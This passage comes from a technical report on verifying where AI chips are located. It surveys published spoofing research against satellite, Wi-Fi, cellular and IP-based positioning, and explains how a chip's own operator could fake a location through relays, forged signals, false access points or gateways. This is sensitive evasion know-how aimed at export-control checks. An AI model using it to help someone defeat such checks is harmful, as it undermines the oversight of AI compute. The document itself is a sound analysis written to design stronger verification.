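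Operators also control the existing defences against spoofing. Equinix's *EPT Technical Concepts* describes software on the company's own receivers that analyses satellite signals and disables the link when it detects interference. This protects Equinix and its customers against an outsider with a transmitter, but it doesn't help a verifier if the operator supplies the false signal.

### Stronger signals from lower orbits

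A stronger signal could remove the need for a roof antenna. Iridium, a satellite phone company, sells Satellite Time and Location (STL), which its satellites broadcast from about 780 kilometres up, compared with more than 20,000 for GPS. Iridium advertises a signal about 1,000 times stronger than GPS and reception inside buildings without an outdoor antenna. Xona Space Systems, the company behind the test satellite Pulsar-0, advertises about 100 times the power of GPS for its planned constellation. These figures come from the sellers and describe signal strength, not reception in a data hall.

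A factor of 1,000, or 30 dB, would raise the power at the chip in the worked example from −168.5 to −138.5 dBm. If the receiver needed no more power than a GPS receiver, this would leave about 20 dB to spare, and a factor of 100 would leave about 10 dB. A second concrete floor at 31 dB would use up either margin. Modern windows can weaken the signal as much as concrete. *From Cell Towers to Satellites* (2025), a study of satellite phone services at slightly higher frequencies, gives losses of 20 to 30 dB for a concrete wall and 25 to 40 dB for heat-reflecting glass. It treats indoor coverage in cities as an unsolved problem, but partly because phones have weak transmitters, which would not affect a receive-only service.

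Stronger signals could therefore solve the reception problem in many data halls, though not all. If the antenna could sit inside the server, or even inside the chip's package, the operator would no longer install the antenna cable. This would be an improvement, because a dishonest operator would have to interfere with the signal in the air instead of choosing what to plug into the receiver.

The improvement in trust is small, however. STL's encryption makes it hard to forge, but it is still a one-way broadcast, so an operator could receive it in Gdansk and retransmit it beside the server in Kaliningrad. The operator would also have to block the genuine local signal, which takes better shielding because that signal is 30 dB stronger, but a metal enclosure around the rack could provide it. Iridium's satellites can also receive, so they could in principle time a reply from the ground, but that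 would be a round-trip measurement, not ordinary satellite positioning.

### Spoofing tests against an unwitting victim

Researchers have spoofed satellite receivers on ships, in cars and in laboratories. In most of these tests, the attacker was an outsider who had to overpower the genuine signals from a distance without raising suspicion. A chip's operator has neither problem. Many of the unsuccessful attacks failed because of limits on range or concealment, so the successes apply more readily to chips than the failures do.

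Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, recognised this difference early on. They built a portable spoofer to find out which attacks were hard in practice, and sorted the possible attacks into three grades. The last column applies these grades to a chip.

| Grade | Equipment | Defence | Against the chip's own operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplistic | A commercial signal simulator | Watch for lost signals or sudden jumps in time | Fails if the receiver starts up on the false signal, since nothing jumps |
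| Intermediate | A small device that tracks the real signals and imitates them | Compare the directions of the signals, using several antennas | Works only if the operator cannot feed the antenna inputs separately |
| Sophisticated | One such device for each antenna | Cryptographic authentication | Stops forged data but not relayed signals |

A simulator then cost up to $400,000 to buy, or less than $1,000 a week to rent. It was bulky and easy to notice near somebody else's antenna. Humphreys and colleagues pointed out that its size and visibility don't matter when the receiver's custodian is part of the deception, as when a fishing skipper spoofs the onboard monitoring unit to fish in forbidden waters. A chip operator likewise has custody of the receiver. The team did not broadcast its signals, to avoid breaking US radio rules, so this first work showed more about what the device could generate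 than about what it could do in the field.

The field test took place in June 2013 on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how a University of Texas team on the upper deck used a briefcase-sized device to aim faint false GPS signals at the ship's two antennas. The team slowly made the false signals stronger than the real ones, until the receivers followed them without triggering an alarm.

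Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe how the spoofer made the ship appear to drift sideways, as if in an ocean current, and the captain steered to correct the drift. Each correction took the ship further off course while the chart showed it on track. The false drift was half a metre per second until the ship was 200 metres off its intended track, then two metres per second until it was 700 metres off. After that the ship sailed parallel to the intended track.

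Bhatti and Humphreys ran the ship's recorded data through a detector that compared the GPS position with the compass heading and an assumed steady speed of 15 knots, because the ship's speed sensor was out of order. The detector missed the slow stage of the attack but caught the fast stage in four of five runs, which differed only in when it made its checks. The experiment covered one ship and one set of receivers. The researchers doubted that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors would catch such a slow attack in time.

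That detector had independent evidence of how the ship was moving, which a chip in a rack lacks, and the chip is not supposed to move at all. A motion sensor could in theory detect a move between countries, but chips are switched off in transit. An operator who connects the false signal before switching the server on also avoids the delicate part of the yacht test, which was dragging the receiver away from a true position.

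By 2018 spoofing equipment had become cheap. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a portable spoofer from off-the-shelf parts for about $223. They tested it on a phone in a car, at night in an empty car park in Chengdu, with a permit from the local radio authority. From a second car up to 50 metres away, the spoofer took over the phone's position in about 35 to 62 seconds on average. A fifth of the attempts failed at 50 metres, and all of them failed at 60 metres. Once the phone was following the false signal, it continued to do so through 15 minutes of continuous driving.

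Zeng and colleagues also tested whether drivers would notice the false positions. Their software searched for false positions that would make the navigation instructions fit the real roads, so that "turn right" came only where there was a right turn. They tested this on the road by driving their own car under attack. They also had 40 participants in the United States and China use a driving simulator, and told them that they were trying out driving software. Of these, 38 followed the instructions to the wrong destinations.

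The figure of 38 out of 40 describes how people behaved in a simulator, not how often spoofing fools receivers. It still has some bearing on verification, because nearly all the participants trusted the navigation even though they could see the streets around them. A verifier who gets a pair of coordinates from a distant server has no surroundings to check them against. The price of spoofing is more directly relevant. Motallebighomi and colleagues later put the cost of basic spoofing hardware below $100, and a single AI server costs thousands of times as much.

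### Tests aimed at authenticated signals

All the attacks described so far worked because anyone can imitate civilian GPS messages. Motallebighomi and colleagues' selective-delay device leaves the messages unchanged.

The spoofer was built from radio equipment costing less than $1,500 and tested on a commercial receiver, the u-blox M8N, and on a software receiver. It moved the computed position by up to almost 4,000 kilometres. It also made the receiver appear to travel a 2.4-kilometre path around a reservoir 6 kilometres away. The process added a delay of less than 24 milliseconds, mostly from waiting for each bit of the navigation message to arrive. This is far below the many seconds that OSNMA's clock check allows.

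Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometres apart, within the distance the test achieved, so an operator in Shanghai might be able to claim to be in Singapore using only local equipment. The researchers also showed that two networked receiving stations in suitable parts of the world would be enough to claim any location on Earth.

Commercial receivers could not yet check signatures, so the team used ordinary signals, on the reasoning that unchanged messages would pass.

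*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial receivers, from Septentrio and u-blox, and two software receivers, all of which check signatures using OSNMA. OSNMA relies on an independent local time, which a receiver gets from an internal clock, a network time server or the host computer. If an attacker falsifies the local time and the satellite time by the same amount, the two agree and the check passes.

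As a control, the team replayed Galileo signals more than 30 seconds old to the Septentrio receiver without changing its clock. The receiver did not start authentication. When they also falsified the network time it relied on, the receiver accepted signals 150 seconds old and showed a difference of 0.061 seconds between the two clocks. The u-blox receiver, which got the time from the host computer or from a command, authenticated a recording more than two days old.

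Replay gives only the position where someone recorded the signal. Wang and colleagues instead forged signals for places they chose, using keys that Galileo had already published. They forged four positions in turn, one of them in the middle of the Atlantic, and the u-blox receiver reported each one as authenticated. In another test, they forged signals on two Galileo frequencies at once, for receivers that compare them. The position from each frequency was within about 0.6 metres of the target on average, and authentication held for a full hour.

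The false clock is a serious extra hurdle for an outsider, and the signals worked reliably only within 4 metres, even at the highest power setting. The chip's operator, however, controls the host computer and the network connection, which are two of the three sources of local time that the researchers list. The operator can also send the signals through a cable, which removes the range limit.

Wang and colleagues recommend authenticated network time, a ban on large backward jumps in the clock, and satellite keys that differ by region. The first two would stop the operator from setting the clock back. A distant verifier could also check the satellite time against its own clock if the chip signed that time together with the verifier's fresh challenge. The time in forged OSNMA signals lags real time, usually by at least 30 seconds, because the forger has to wait for the keys, so the verifier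 could reject the report. With this check, OSNMA would make forgery from old keys impractical and push a dishonest operator towards relaying live signals or delaying them selectively. The check would not catch those methods, because they add only milliseconds of delay.

### Several receivers at once

Tippenhauer and colleagues showed that checking the spacing between receivers exposes a single spoofing transmitter. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this check for receivers in the open. The method allows a small error in the spacing, no larger than the natural noise in satellite positioning.

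Their design uses at least four synchronised transmitters, each imitating one satellite from a point on the line between that satellite and the target area. They suggest using drones to carry the transmitters. Each receiver in the area then gets the signals with nearly the right relative delays for its place in the group, so the attacker does not need to know where each receiver is.

In tests of a prototype on real receivers, two receivers about 10 metres apart kept their spacing with an average error of 0.97 metres, at locations a kilometre from the centre of the target area. The larger test was a simulation, in which the attack went undetected by four receivers in a square formation across a square kilometre. Tibaldo and colleagues also found that a dedicated array of widely spaced receivers could eventually recognise the attack by gathering statistics on the small errors, but this would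 need more equipment and take longer.

A chip operator who can wire a separate feed to each receiver does not need drones. The result matters for the sealed unit with its own antennas, which would have to detect false signals in the air. If those antennas were only a metre or two apart, spacing alone would not protect the unit, because the error in the test was already below a metre. The unit would also need to measure signal directions or collect data for longer.

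### Receivers and defences not tested

These experiments targeted a yacht's navigation equipment, a phone, commercial receiver modules and software receivers. None tested a receiver built into a server or an AI chip, or one designed to resist attacks by its owner. All of these targets use the same basic positioning calculation, so the results are good evidence about a standard receiver that a chipmaker might buy and install, but weaker evidence about a purpose-built one.

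These experiments also left direction finding largely untested. Bhatti and Humphreys considered a two-antenna receiver especially promising for ships, partly because a ship has room for it, but the yacht did not carry one. Motallebighomi and colleagues excluded direction-finding checks from the start. None of the tests attacked signals with a hidden or encrypted spreading code, such as Chimera or Galileo's new authentication service, so they did not measure how much harder those codes make selective delay. The more important test for chip verification would be a live relay from an antenna in a permitted country, with the operator free to choose the cable, the clock source and the shielding.

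## Experiments on Wi-Fi and cellular positioning

Phones can find their position in many buildings where satellite signals are too weak, because they also use signals from nearby Wi-Fi access points and mobile phone masts, which need no view of the sky. In a data hall, these signals are not a trustworthy substitute for satellite signals, because the hall's operator controls which of them a chip can receive.

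### From a list of access points to a position

A Wi-Fi access point regularly broadcasts a short message, called a beacon, that contains a 48-bit identifier. A device records the identifiers it receives and the strength of each signal, then sends the list over the internet to a positioning service. The service looks up the identifiers in a database of known access point positions. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) describes two designs. Google's service calculates the device's position and returns it, while Apple's returns the access points' positions and leaves the calculation to the device. Both companies fill their databases from phones that have already determined their own positions and report the access points around them.

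Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, give a common form of the calculation. It finds the position p that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ (‖p − aⱼ‖ / sⱼ)²

Here aⱼ is the listed position of access point j, ‖p − aⱼ‖ is its distance from p, and sⱼ is its signal strength in dBm, a negative number that is closer to zero for stronger signals. The solution is the average of the access points' positions, weighted by 1/sⱼ². For example, if a device detects access points at 0, 60 and 100 metres along a street, with strengths of −50, −70 and −80 dBm, the calculation puts it at about 37 metres. This is lower than the unweighted average of 53 metres because the access point at 0 metres has the strongest signal and therefore the largest weight. Typical accuracy is 10 to 100 metres outdoors and about 5 metres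 indoors.

The estimated position is an average of the access points' locations, so it always falls among them. If every identifier on the list belongs to an access point in New York, the estimate will be in New York even if the device is somewhere else.

Cellular positioning can work in the same way, because each mast broadcasts the identity of its network and cell, which a phone can look up in a database. Measuring signal timing gives a more accurate position. In one 5G method, the device compares the arrival times of reference signals from several base stations (the radio equipment at the masts) and reports the differences to a server in the mobile network, which calculates the position. In another, a base station measures how long a signal takes to travel to the device and back.

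### What the operator controls

Access point identifiers are public, and nothing in a beacon proves which device sent it. The positioning services also don't verify that a device is near the access points it lists. Rye and Levin found that Apple's service would answer a single request sent from one continent that listed access points on two others.

An operator could therefore falsify the list in software or broadcast false beacons to an unmodified radio. If the radio belongs to the host computer, the host can give the chip any list, and the chip's signature doesn't show that the list is genuine. Building the radio into the chip would prevent this, but the chip would still receive any false beacons broadcast nearby.

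In a hall with metal or thick concrete walls, the only signals a device receives may come from equipment the operator installed. This is a problem even for an honest operator, because a new access point enters a database only after passing phones have reported it. If phones in the hall cannot determine their own position, the access points inside may never be listed.

### How easily anyone can look up identifiers

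To imitate a place, an operator needs the identifiers of access points there. Rye and Levin studied Apple's database as a threat to privacy, but their results also show how easily an operator can collect these identifiers. They guessed 1.1 billion identifiers, of which only 2.8 million, or 0.25 per cent, were in the database. But for each correct guess, Apple's service also returned the positions of up to 400 neighbouring access points. This gave them 491 million positions around the world, all collected from one location in the United States without an account or an Apple device. Over a further year of collection, they gathered more than 2 billion.

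The data was also accurate. Rye and Levin compared a sample of it with WiGLE, a public database that volunteers compile. For 98 per cent of the access points listed in both databases, the two positions were within a kilometre of each other. After the study, Apple let owners remove their access points from its database, but WiGLE alone lists more than a billion access points.

Mainland China was almost absent from the data, with only thousands of access points. Rye and Levin suspect that Chinese restrictions on geographic data caused this, and note that requests from inside China might return more. A chip verifier would therefore have trouble interpreting a missing position. A genuine list of access points from Shanghai would usually produce no position, but so would one from a shielded hall in Singapore whose access points no phone had reported.

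### Tests with false access points

*iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments first published in 2009, when Apple devices used a database run by the company Skyhook. The team tested devices in Europe, using laptops to imitate four access points in New York and software radios to jam the genuine access points nearby.

| Device and surroundings | Result |
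|---|---|
| iPod, no genuine access points in range | Showed New York |
| iPod, genuine access points also in range | No position, because the listed places were too far apart |
| iPod, genuine access points jammed | Showed the false position |
| iPhone, genuine access points jammed, false position in New York | Ignored the Wi-Fi result and showed a position based on phone masts |
| iPhone, genuine access points jammed, false position 1 km away | Showed the false position |

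The iPhone did better because it checked the Wi-Fi result against a rough position from phone masts, which limited the error to about a kilometre. The team did not jam or imitate the masts, so the test shows only that a second source helps while it is genuine. A shielded data hall is more like the iPod test with no genuine access points in range, which was the easiest attack and needed no jamming.

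Tippenhauer and colleagues also altered Skyhook's database. They ran an access point at their university under an identifier that Skyhook had listed in the city centre. After several days of reports from ordinary users' devices, Skyhook moved the entry to the university. Apple replaced Skyhook with its own database soon afterwards, but Rye and Levin cite later work in which Feng and colleagues misled the services of Skyhook, Google, Apple and Microsoft.

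By 2013 a hobbyist could carry out the attack. IAPS puts the attack's cost at less than $120 and cites a demonstration by Pierre Dandumont, whose name appears in Hackaday's *Spoofing WiFi AP Based Geolocation*. In Journal du Lapin's *Don’t trust geolocation*, Dandumont reports using less than 100 euros of hardware. At a country house with six genuine networks in range, 20 false ones shifted the position within seconds. At a workplace with 25 genuine networks, he needed 65 false ones, and results in city centres were erratic. This fits the averaging calculation, in which genuine access points dilute the effect of false ones. The attack only partly worked on phones that could also use masts or satellites.

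Phones are still vulnerable. In *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) jammed satellite reception and broadcast false Wi-Fi beacons near Android and iOS devices. The devices fell back on the Wi-Fi position without warning the user. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks*, Liu and Papadimitratos put this attack's cost at under $50.

Some banking and payment apps compare several sources of location, so the researchers also falsified the satellite signals, Wi-Fi beacons and IP address together. This moved a phone's apparent position from Europe to Hong Kong and got past the comparison. Collecting three kinds of location evidence from a chip is therefore less useful than it sounds if the operator controls all three.

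Liu and Papadimitratos propose a better comparison, which calculates positions from many subsets of the available signals and checks whether they agree. It improved detection accuracy by up to 62 per cent over earlier methods. But it assumes that an attacker cannot remove every genuine signal, which is reasonable for a phone in a city street but not for a rack in the attacker's own building.

*Location corroboration using passive observations of IEEE 802.11 Access Points* suggests checking the running timestamp in each beacon to support a claimed position. This could expose an old recording if the verifier had its own receiver near that position to supply the correct values. It would not expose beacons relayed live from there, because their timestamps would still be correct.

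### False base stations on 4G and 5G

Imitating a cellular base station is harder than imitating a Wi-Fi access point, because mobile networks use cryptographic authentication. But a phone chooses a base station from unauthenticated broadcasts before the phone and the network prove their identities to each other. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) identifies this gap as the reason false base stations remain feasible in 5G.

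In *From Spoofing to Trust*, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) built a false 5G base station from a laptop and a software radio and tested it on four phones and a tablet. They were studying forged emergency alerts, which other researchers had already demonstrated on 4G and then on 5G with commercial equipment. All five devices selected the false station immediately when it broadcast their home network's code. When it broadcast a different network's code, all five still selected it after a delay, as long as no genuine home cell was available, which is the condition a shielded hall creates.

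A device that locates itself by cell identity relies on the same kind of broadcast, though the test did not measure location. The false station lacked the network's keys, so it could not complete a device's registration. A verifier could therefore require a registered connection instead of a list of cells. That would rule out a simple imitation of a station, but not a relay to a genuine mast elsewhere. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* describes published attacks that relay the authentication exchange.

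### Position computed by the mobile network

All the methods tested above rely on the device's side to report the signals it received. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) calls this self-positioning and concludes that no form of it is reliable if someone has a motive to lie. The strongest alternative is for the mobile network to take the measurements itself.

3GPP, which writes the mobile standards, has already accepted this argument for phones that connect through satellites. One satellite cell can cover a very large area, and a phone might report a false position to connect through another country's network. *NTN-based 6G Localization* (2023) describes a planned check that does not use the phone's own report and is accurate to about 10 kilometres, which would be enough to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad but not Singapore from Johor Bahru. According to *5G NR Non-Terrestrial Networks*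 (2026), the standards released in June 2024 added support for this check, using several round-trip times to a single satellite.

Focarelli, Pourafzal and colleagues (2026), in *UE-Side Location Privacy for 5G NR Uplink Positioning*, set out the calculation for a 5G base station on the ground:

d = (c / 2) × (T − P)

The base station measures the round-trip time and subtracts the time the device took to process the signal and reply. Multiplying the result by half the speed of light gives the distance to the device. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the calculated distance.

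Measuring the round-trip time of signals exposes a relay. If a base station in Gdansk exchanged signals with a chip in Kaliningrad through 100 kilometres of fibre, the round trip would take an extra millisecond and the chip would appear to be at least 150 kilometres away. Satellite positioning has no equivalent check, because its signals travel only one way.

The operator could attack this measurement in two ways. First, if P comes from the device itself, the operator could make the device overstate it by a millisecond, which would cancel the delay. A tamper-resistant radio with a fixed reply time would prevent that. Second, the operator could send the reply from somewhere other than the chip's location. The base station times a reference signal, and *Sec5GLoc* (2025) notes that such signals are typically unauthenticated even where 5G encrypts and authenticates the location report. An operator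 might therefore use a transmitter in Gdansk to send the expected reference signal on time, while the chip's authenticated data arrived later from Kaliningrad.

No one has published a test of this against a chip, but related results make it plausible. *Location Estimation and Recovery using 5G Positioning* (2023) warns that an outsider can shorten as well as lengthen distances measured with 5G positioning signals. Focarelli and colleagues, who aim to protect users' privacy, simulate four ways a device can distort its own reference signals to mislead a base station while trying to keep its data connection working. They also test a countermeasure in which the base station compares the timing of two reference signals, which would catch a device that altered only one of them.

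The verifier must also trust both whoever runs the base station and the channel that carries the result. IAPS points out that several protocols mobile networks use for location have long histories of exploitation. The Texas A&M proposal, 5G CATS, addresses the first concern by keeping the base station out of the operator's control.

### Secure Wi-Fi ranging

Wi-Fi can also measure round-trip times. Tippenhauer and colleagues concluded that, to stop a relay, the access point and the device would have to authenticate each other and either keep their clocks tightly synchronised or time a challenge and response to within nanoseconds. A radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so even a short detour would cause a detectable delay. In 2009, this would have required substantial changes to the hardware and software of both the access point and the device.

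The Wi-Fi standard has since adopted much of this approach. The 802.11az amendment, published in 2023, defines a secure form of ranging that protects the messages cryptographically and makes the timed part of the radio signal unpredictable. This form of ranging avoids the weakness of 5G's reference signals because an attacker cannot send the right signal early.

A secure range measurement proves that the chip's radio is close to a particular access point. The verifier must also know where the access point is, and an operator who can ship servers to another country can ship an access point with them. Somebody other than the operator would have to install it, seal it and check that it stayed in place. This takes less work than inspecting every chip, since one access point could serve many racks, but it still requires a trusted device at every approved site. If the verifier located that device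 with a signed latency measurement instead of an inspection, it could measure the chips directly in the same way.

### The cost of a radio, and where these methods still help

The Wi-Fi card in Dandumont's demonstration cost at most about 25 euros, and an operator could plug a similar card into any server. But a plug-in radio shows only its own location. Abdou describes the same weakness in trusted hardware generally, where a dishonest party borrows a genuine location module in another place and presents that module's answers as its own.

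To tie the radio to the chip, the manufacturer would have to build it into the die or the package. IAPS expects Wi-Fi and cellular methods to need at least an antenna on the die, and thinks manufacturers would rather not give up the space. The antenna would also have to work inside a metal server case, in a hall full of radio noise. This approach would not work for chips already sold, because a software update cannot add a radio.

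Wi-Fi and cellular positioning may still be good enough for checking operators that IAPS calls minimally adversarial. A cheap radio in the host computer could reveal that a supplier had sent a server to the wrong site or that an inventory was out of date. An operator would have to falsify the result deliberately, and an inspector might later find the transmitter or the altered software. This is unlikely to deter a smuggler, who already risks prosecution and would need only about $50 of equipment to imitate another city's access points.

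## Measurements of IP geolocation as it is used today

IP geolocation estimates a chip's location from the internet address its messages come from, so it needs no radio. Companies such as MaxMind, DB-IP, IP2Location and IPinfo sell databases that list a place for each address, which websites use to detect fraud, choose advertisements and enforce regional restrictions. A lookup takes a fraction of a second and works for chips already sold, so this is the easiest location evidence for a verifier to collect.

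### What an internet address identifies

An internet (IP) address identifies a network interface, the point where a machine connects to a network. Routers forward traffic based on which neighbouring network should get it next, and don't need the interface's physical location. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, often 256 addresses at a time, and these announcements spread from router to router around the world. If a network in another country starts to announce a block instead, traffic for that block goes there, and the addresses stay the same.

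One address can also serve many machines. Data centres and offices often give their machines private addresses that work only inside the site. A gateway replaces these with its own public address in outgoing traffic, so an outsider sees the same address however many machines are behind it.

*IP Geolocation Workshop Report* (Livingood, Pauly and Iyengar, 2026) states that IP addresses "were not designed to carry geographic meaning". Any link between an address and a place comes from a record or measurement that someone made.

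### How databases choose a place

An IP geolocation database lists one location for a whole range of addresses and uses several sources to choose it. The address holder, the organisation with the right to use that range, writes most of those sources.

| Source | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry record | The holder's name and postal address, and often a country for the block | The address holder |
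| Geofeed | A country, region and city for each block | The address holder |
| Host name | A machine's name, which may include a city or airport code | The address holder or its customer |
| User reports | Corrections sent to the database company | Anyone, including the address holder |
| Delay probes | Reply times measured from servers at known places | The database company |

Five regional registries, each covering roughly a continent, allocate IP addresses and publish records of who holds them. A record may give the postal address of a head office far from the machines. Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026) report in *WHEREIS* that one registry checks an applicant's region before allocating addresses, but afterwards investigates only when somebody complains. In one case they verified, the registry record for an African address block listed an organisation in Burkina Faso, while a server using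 one of the addresses was in Ashburn, Virginia.

Geofeeds, a newer source, are files in which networks announce where their addresses are. RFC 8805, a standard from 2020, defines the file format, and the later RFC 9632 describes how the holder of an address block can link to the file from the block's registry record. *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* (Desai, Yu and Thottungal Valapu, 2025) explains that a database that infers locations can be out of date for some time after a network moves its addresses, and that a geofeed lets the network announce the change itself. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than 5,000 geofeeds covered nearly 335 million addresses of the older and still common type, IPv4. That is about ten times the figure for October 2023.

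Gasser and Beverly downloaded every geofeed they could find, once a week for three months. Each week, between 12 and 20 per cent of the links did not work. In the last week, about a fifth of the files they obtained broke the format rules. About 281,000 blocks appeared in more than one geofeed, and only 1,249 of them, or 0.4 per cent, were listed in different countries. This low rate is weak evidence that geofeeds agree, because nearly nine-tenths of the overlap came from two companies, Metronet and Cloudflare, that each published the same blocks in two files. In one conflict, one geofeed placed a block in Sydney and another placed it in Singapore. The first file also contained a garbled line that was probably meant to place the same block in Hong Kong.

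RFC 9632 requires users to ignore a geofeed's entries for any address block whose registry record does not link to that file, which prevents strangers from relabelling other people's addresses. The standard also lets holders sign their geofeeds, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed geofeeds. Like a chip's signature, both measures establish only who wrote an entry. A holder can write "Singapore" beside a block it uses in Shanghai and still pass both checks.

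Host names can mislead even when nobody intends it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) describes a router owned by the network company GTT, which normally puts airport codes in its routers' names. This router's name contained "mct", the code for Muscat in Oman, but reply times showed that the router was in North America.

*Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* reports that many database companies also accept corrections from customers without a clear way to check them. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, who wrote the paper, all work for IPinfo, which sells a database built on its own delay measurements, so they have a commercial reason to criticise the alternatives. But they are right that delay probes are the only source of location data that the address holder does not supply. The holder can still make probing harder by configuring its machines to ignore test messages.

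### Accuracy for homes, phones and servers

Researchers have questioned the reliability of IP geolocation databases for at least 15 years. Poese and colleagues published *IP Geolocation Databases: Unreliable?* in 2011, and in 2017 Gharaibeh and colleagues examined how public and commercial databases locate routers. Studies from 2026 show that accuracy depends heavily on what kind of machine uses the address.

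IP geolocation databases usually identify the correct country for home, school and office connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested the databases of MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. The reference locations came from measurement devices, whose positions were reported by their hosts, and from schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country. Many of these errors confused neighbouring countries, such as Germany and France, but two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

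City-level accuracy was much more uneven. The median error on fixed connections was 3 to 16 kilometres, depending on the database, but on mobile networks it was 179 to 207 kilometres. More than half the observations in Asia and Africa were off by over 100 kilometres, compared with 9 to 20 per cent in Europe. Nabi and colleagues traced much of this to the size of the IP address ranges. About 70 per cent of mobile ranges included users more than 100 kilometres apart, so no single location could be accurate for all of them. MaxMind publishes a margin of error with each location, but the actual error exceeded it in 51 per cent of cases.

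Nabi and colleagues found an error rate below 1 per cent at the country level, but only for ordinary connections whose users weren't hiding anything. They had deliberately removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, to exclude VPNs and shared gateways.

Servers are a closer match for AI chips, and the databases do much worse on them. Leung and Gasser collected 4,487 "looking glasses", which are servers that network and hosting companies open to the public for testing connections. They compared each server's advertised location with the databases' answers, after removing servers whose reply times made the advertised location impossible. The results for IPv4 addresses were:

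| Database | Right country (%) | Right city (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DB-IP, free version | 56.7 | 22.0 |
| DB-IP, paid version | 64.7 | 30.4 |
| IP2Location | 56.3 | 27.4 |
| MaxMind, free version | 58.7 | 15.9 |
| MaxMind, paid version | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| IPinfo | 95.7 | 78.3 |

For IPv6, the newer type of address, no database got the country right for even 70 per cent of the servers.

Leung and Gasser work for IPinfo and used its probes to decide which servers to remove, which is a reason to treat the ranking with some caution. However, they removed only 56 IPv4 addresses based on the probes, and IPinfo would still score about 94 per cent if all 56 counted as its errors. The other databases' low scores are harder to dismiss, because the servers' advertised locations had passed a physical test.

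The same four companies' databases gave the wrong country for fewer than 1 per cent of home and school connections. The difference is probably because a home broadband provider normally serves one country, while a hosting company can hold addresses in one country and use them on another continent. Beverly and colleagues report that staff at the North American registry described a hosting company that used North American addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia. The registry told them that this broke none of its rules.

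Databases can also list routers in the wrong place. A traceroute lists the routers along a network path and the time each takes to reply. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) used these times to find addresses whose listed locations were implausible. About 1,900 of the addresses it corrected, or 30 per cent, were in a different country from the one listed. Among the suspect addresses, the databases placed too many in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China.

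Geolocation databases also tend to be wrong in the cases that matter most to a verifier, when addresses are used outside the region on the official record. Beverly and colleagues tested 62,084 IPv4 blocks and found that the registry's region, the holder's postal address and the measured location all matched for 98.2 per cent of them. Of the blocks in use outside their recorded region, DB-IP placed 7 to 38 per cent elsewhere, MaxMind 19 to 47 per cent and IPinfo 65 to 92 per cent, depending on the registry. IPinfo, Gasser's employer, again had the highest figures, but the low figures are consistent with some databases repeating the registry record.

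### A chip behind a gateway

Even if the database is perfect, the IP address may not belong to the site where the chip is. Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore but runs it in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The company also has a small server in Singapore, connected to the Shanghai site by the kind of encrypted link many multinational firms use between offices.

The verifier sends a fresh challenge to the Singapore server, which acts as the gateway and passes it to Shanghai. The chip there signs the challenge, and the reply returns by the same path. The gateway forwards the reply to the verifier with its own public address as the source, for example 203.0.113.10 (an address reserved for documentation). The verifier can then make the following checks.

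| Check | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | 203.0.113.10 | The gateway |
| Registry record | A company in Singapore | The address holder |
| IP geolocation database | Singapore | The gateway |
| Traceroute to the address | Ends in Singapore | The gateway |
| Ordinary reply time from a server in Singapore | About 1 millisecond | The gateway |
| Signature on the reply | Valid | The chip, wherever it is |

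All of these results are correct. The gateway is in Singapore and the chip did sign the challenge, but together these facts don't show that the chip is in Singapore. The table leaves out how long the signed reply takes, which would be at least 38 milliseconds longer because the signal has to travel to Shanghai and back.

VPN companies sell similar gateways to the public, and remote workers have used them to hide which country they are in. Abdou's 2015 thesis cites studies in which hiding an address behind a VPN defeated many of the major database services. A verifier can subscribe to lists of known VPN addresses and reject them, but those lists are most useful against popular services with thousands of customers. A gateway that one company uses only for its own chips would look much like any other rented server.

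### Where VPN servers really are

In the example, the company had to put a gateway in Singapore, but VPN companies have shown that a geolocation database may list the desired country even when the gateway is somewhere else.

Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN services, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One service advertised servers in North Korea, Vatican City and all but seven of the world's other sovereign states. The team had been using VPNs to study internet censorship, and became suspicious when they could not reproduce what volunteers inside a censoring country had reported.

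To locate a server, the team drew a disc on a map around each landmark, with a radius equal to the farthest the server could be given its reply time. The server had to be where all the discs overlapped. For example, a machine within 500 kilometres of Bourges in France, 500 kilometres of Cromer in England and 800 kilometres of Randers in Denmark is roughly in Belgium. About 90 per cent of the VPN servers did not respond to ordinary test messages, so the team connected to the landmarks through each server and allowed for the time messages took to travel between its own computer and the server.

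When the overlap covered more than one country, they checked which of them had data centres in the area, and whether neighbouring addresses gave a clearer result. The claimed country was credible for 989 servers (44 per cent), uncertain for 642 (28 per cent) and false for 638 (28 per cent). Of the false claims, 401 also named the wrong continent. Many of the servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands.

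Weinberg and colleagues then looked up the same servers in five databases, which agreed with the VPN companies' claims far more often than the measurements did. For one service, the measurements supported at most 42 per cent of the claims, counting every uncertain case as true, while three of the five databases agreed with 99 per cent.

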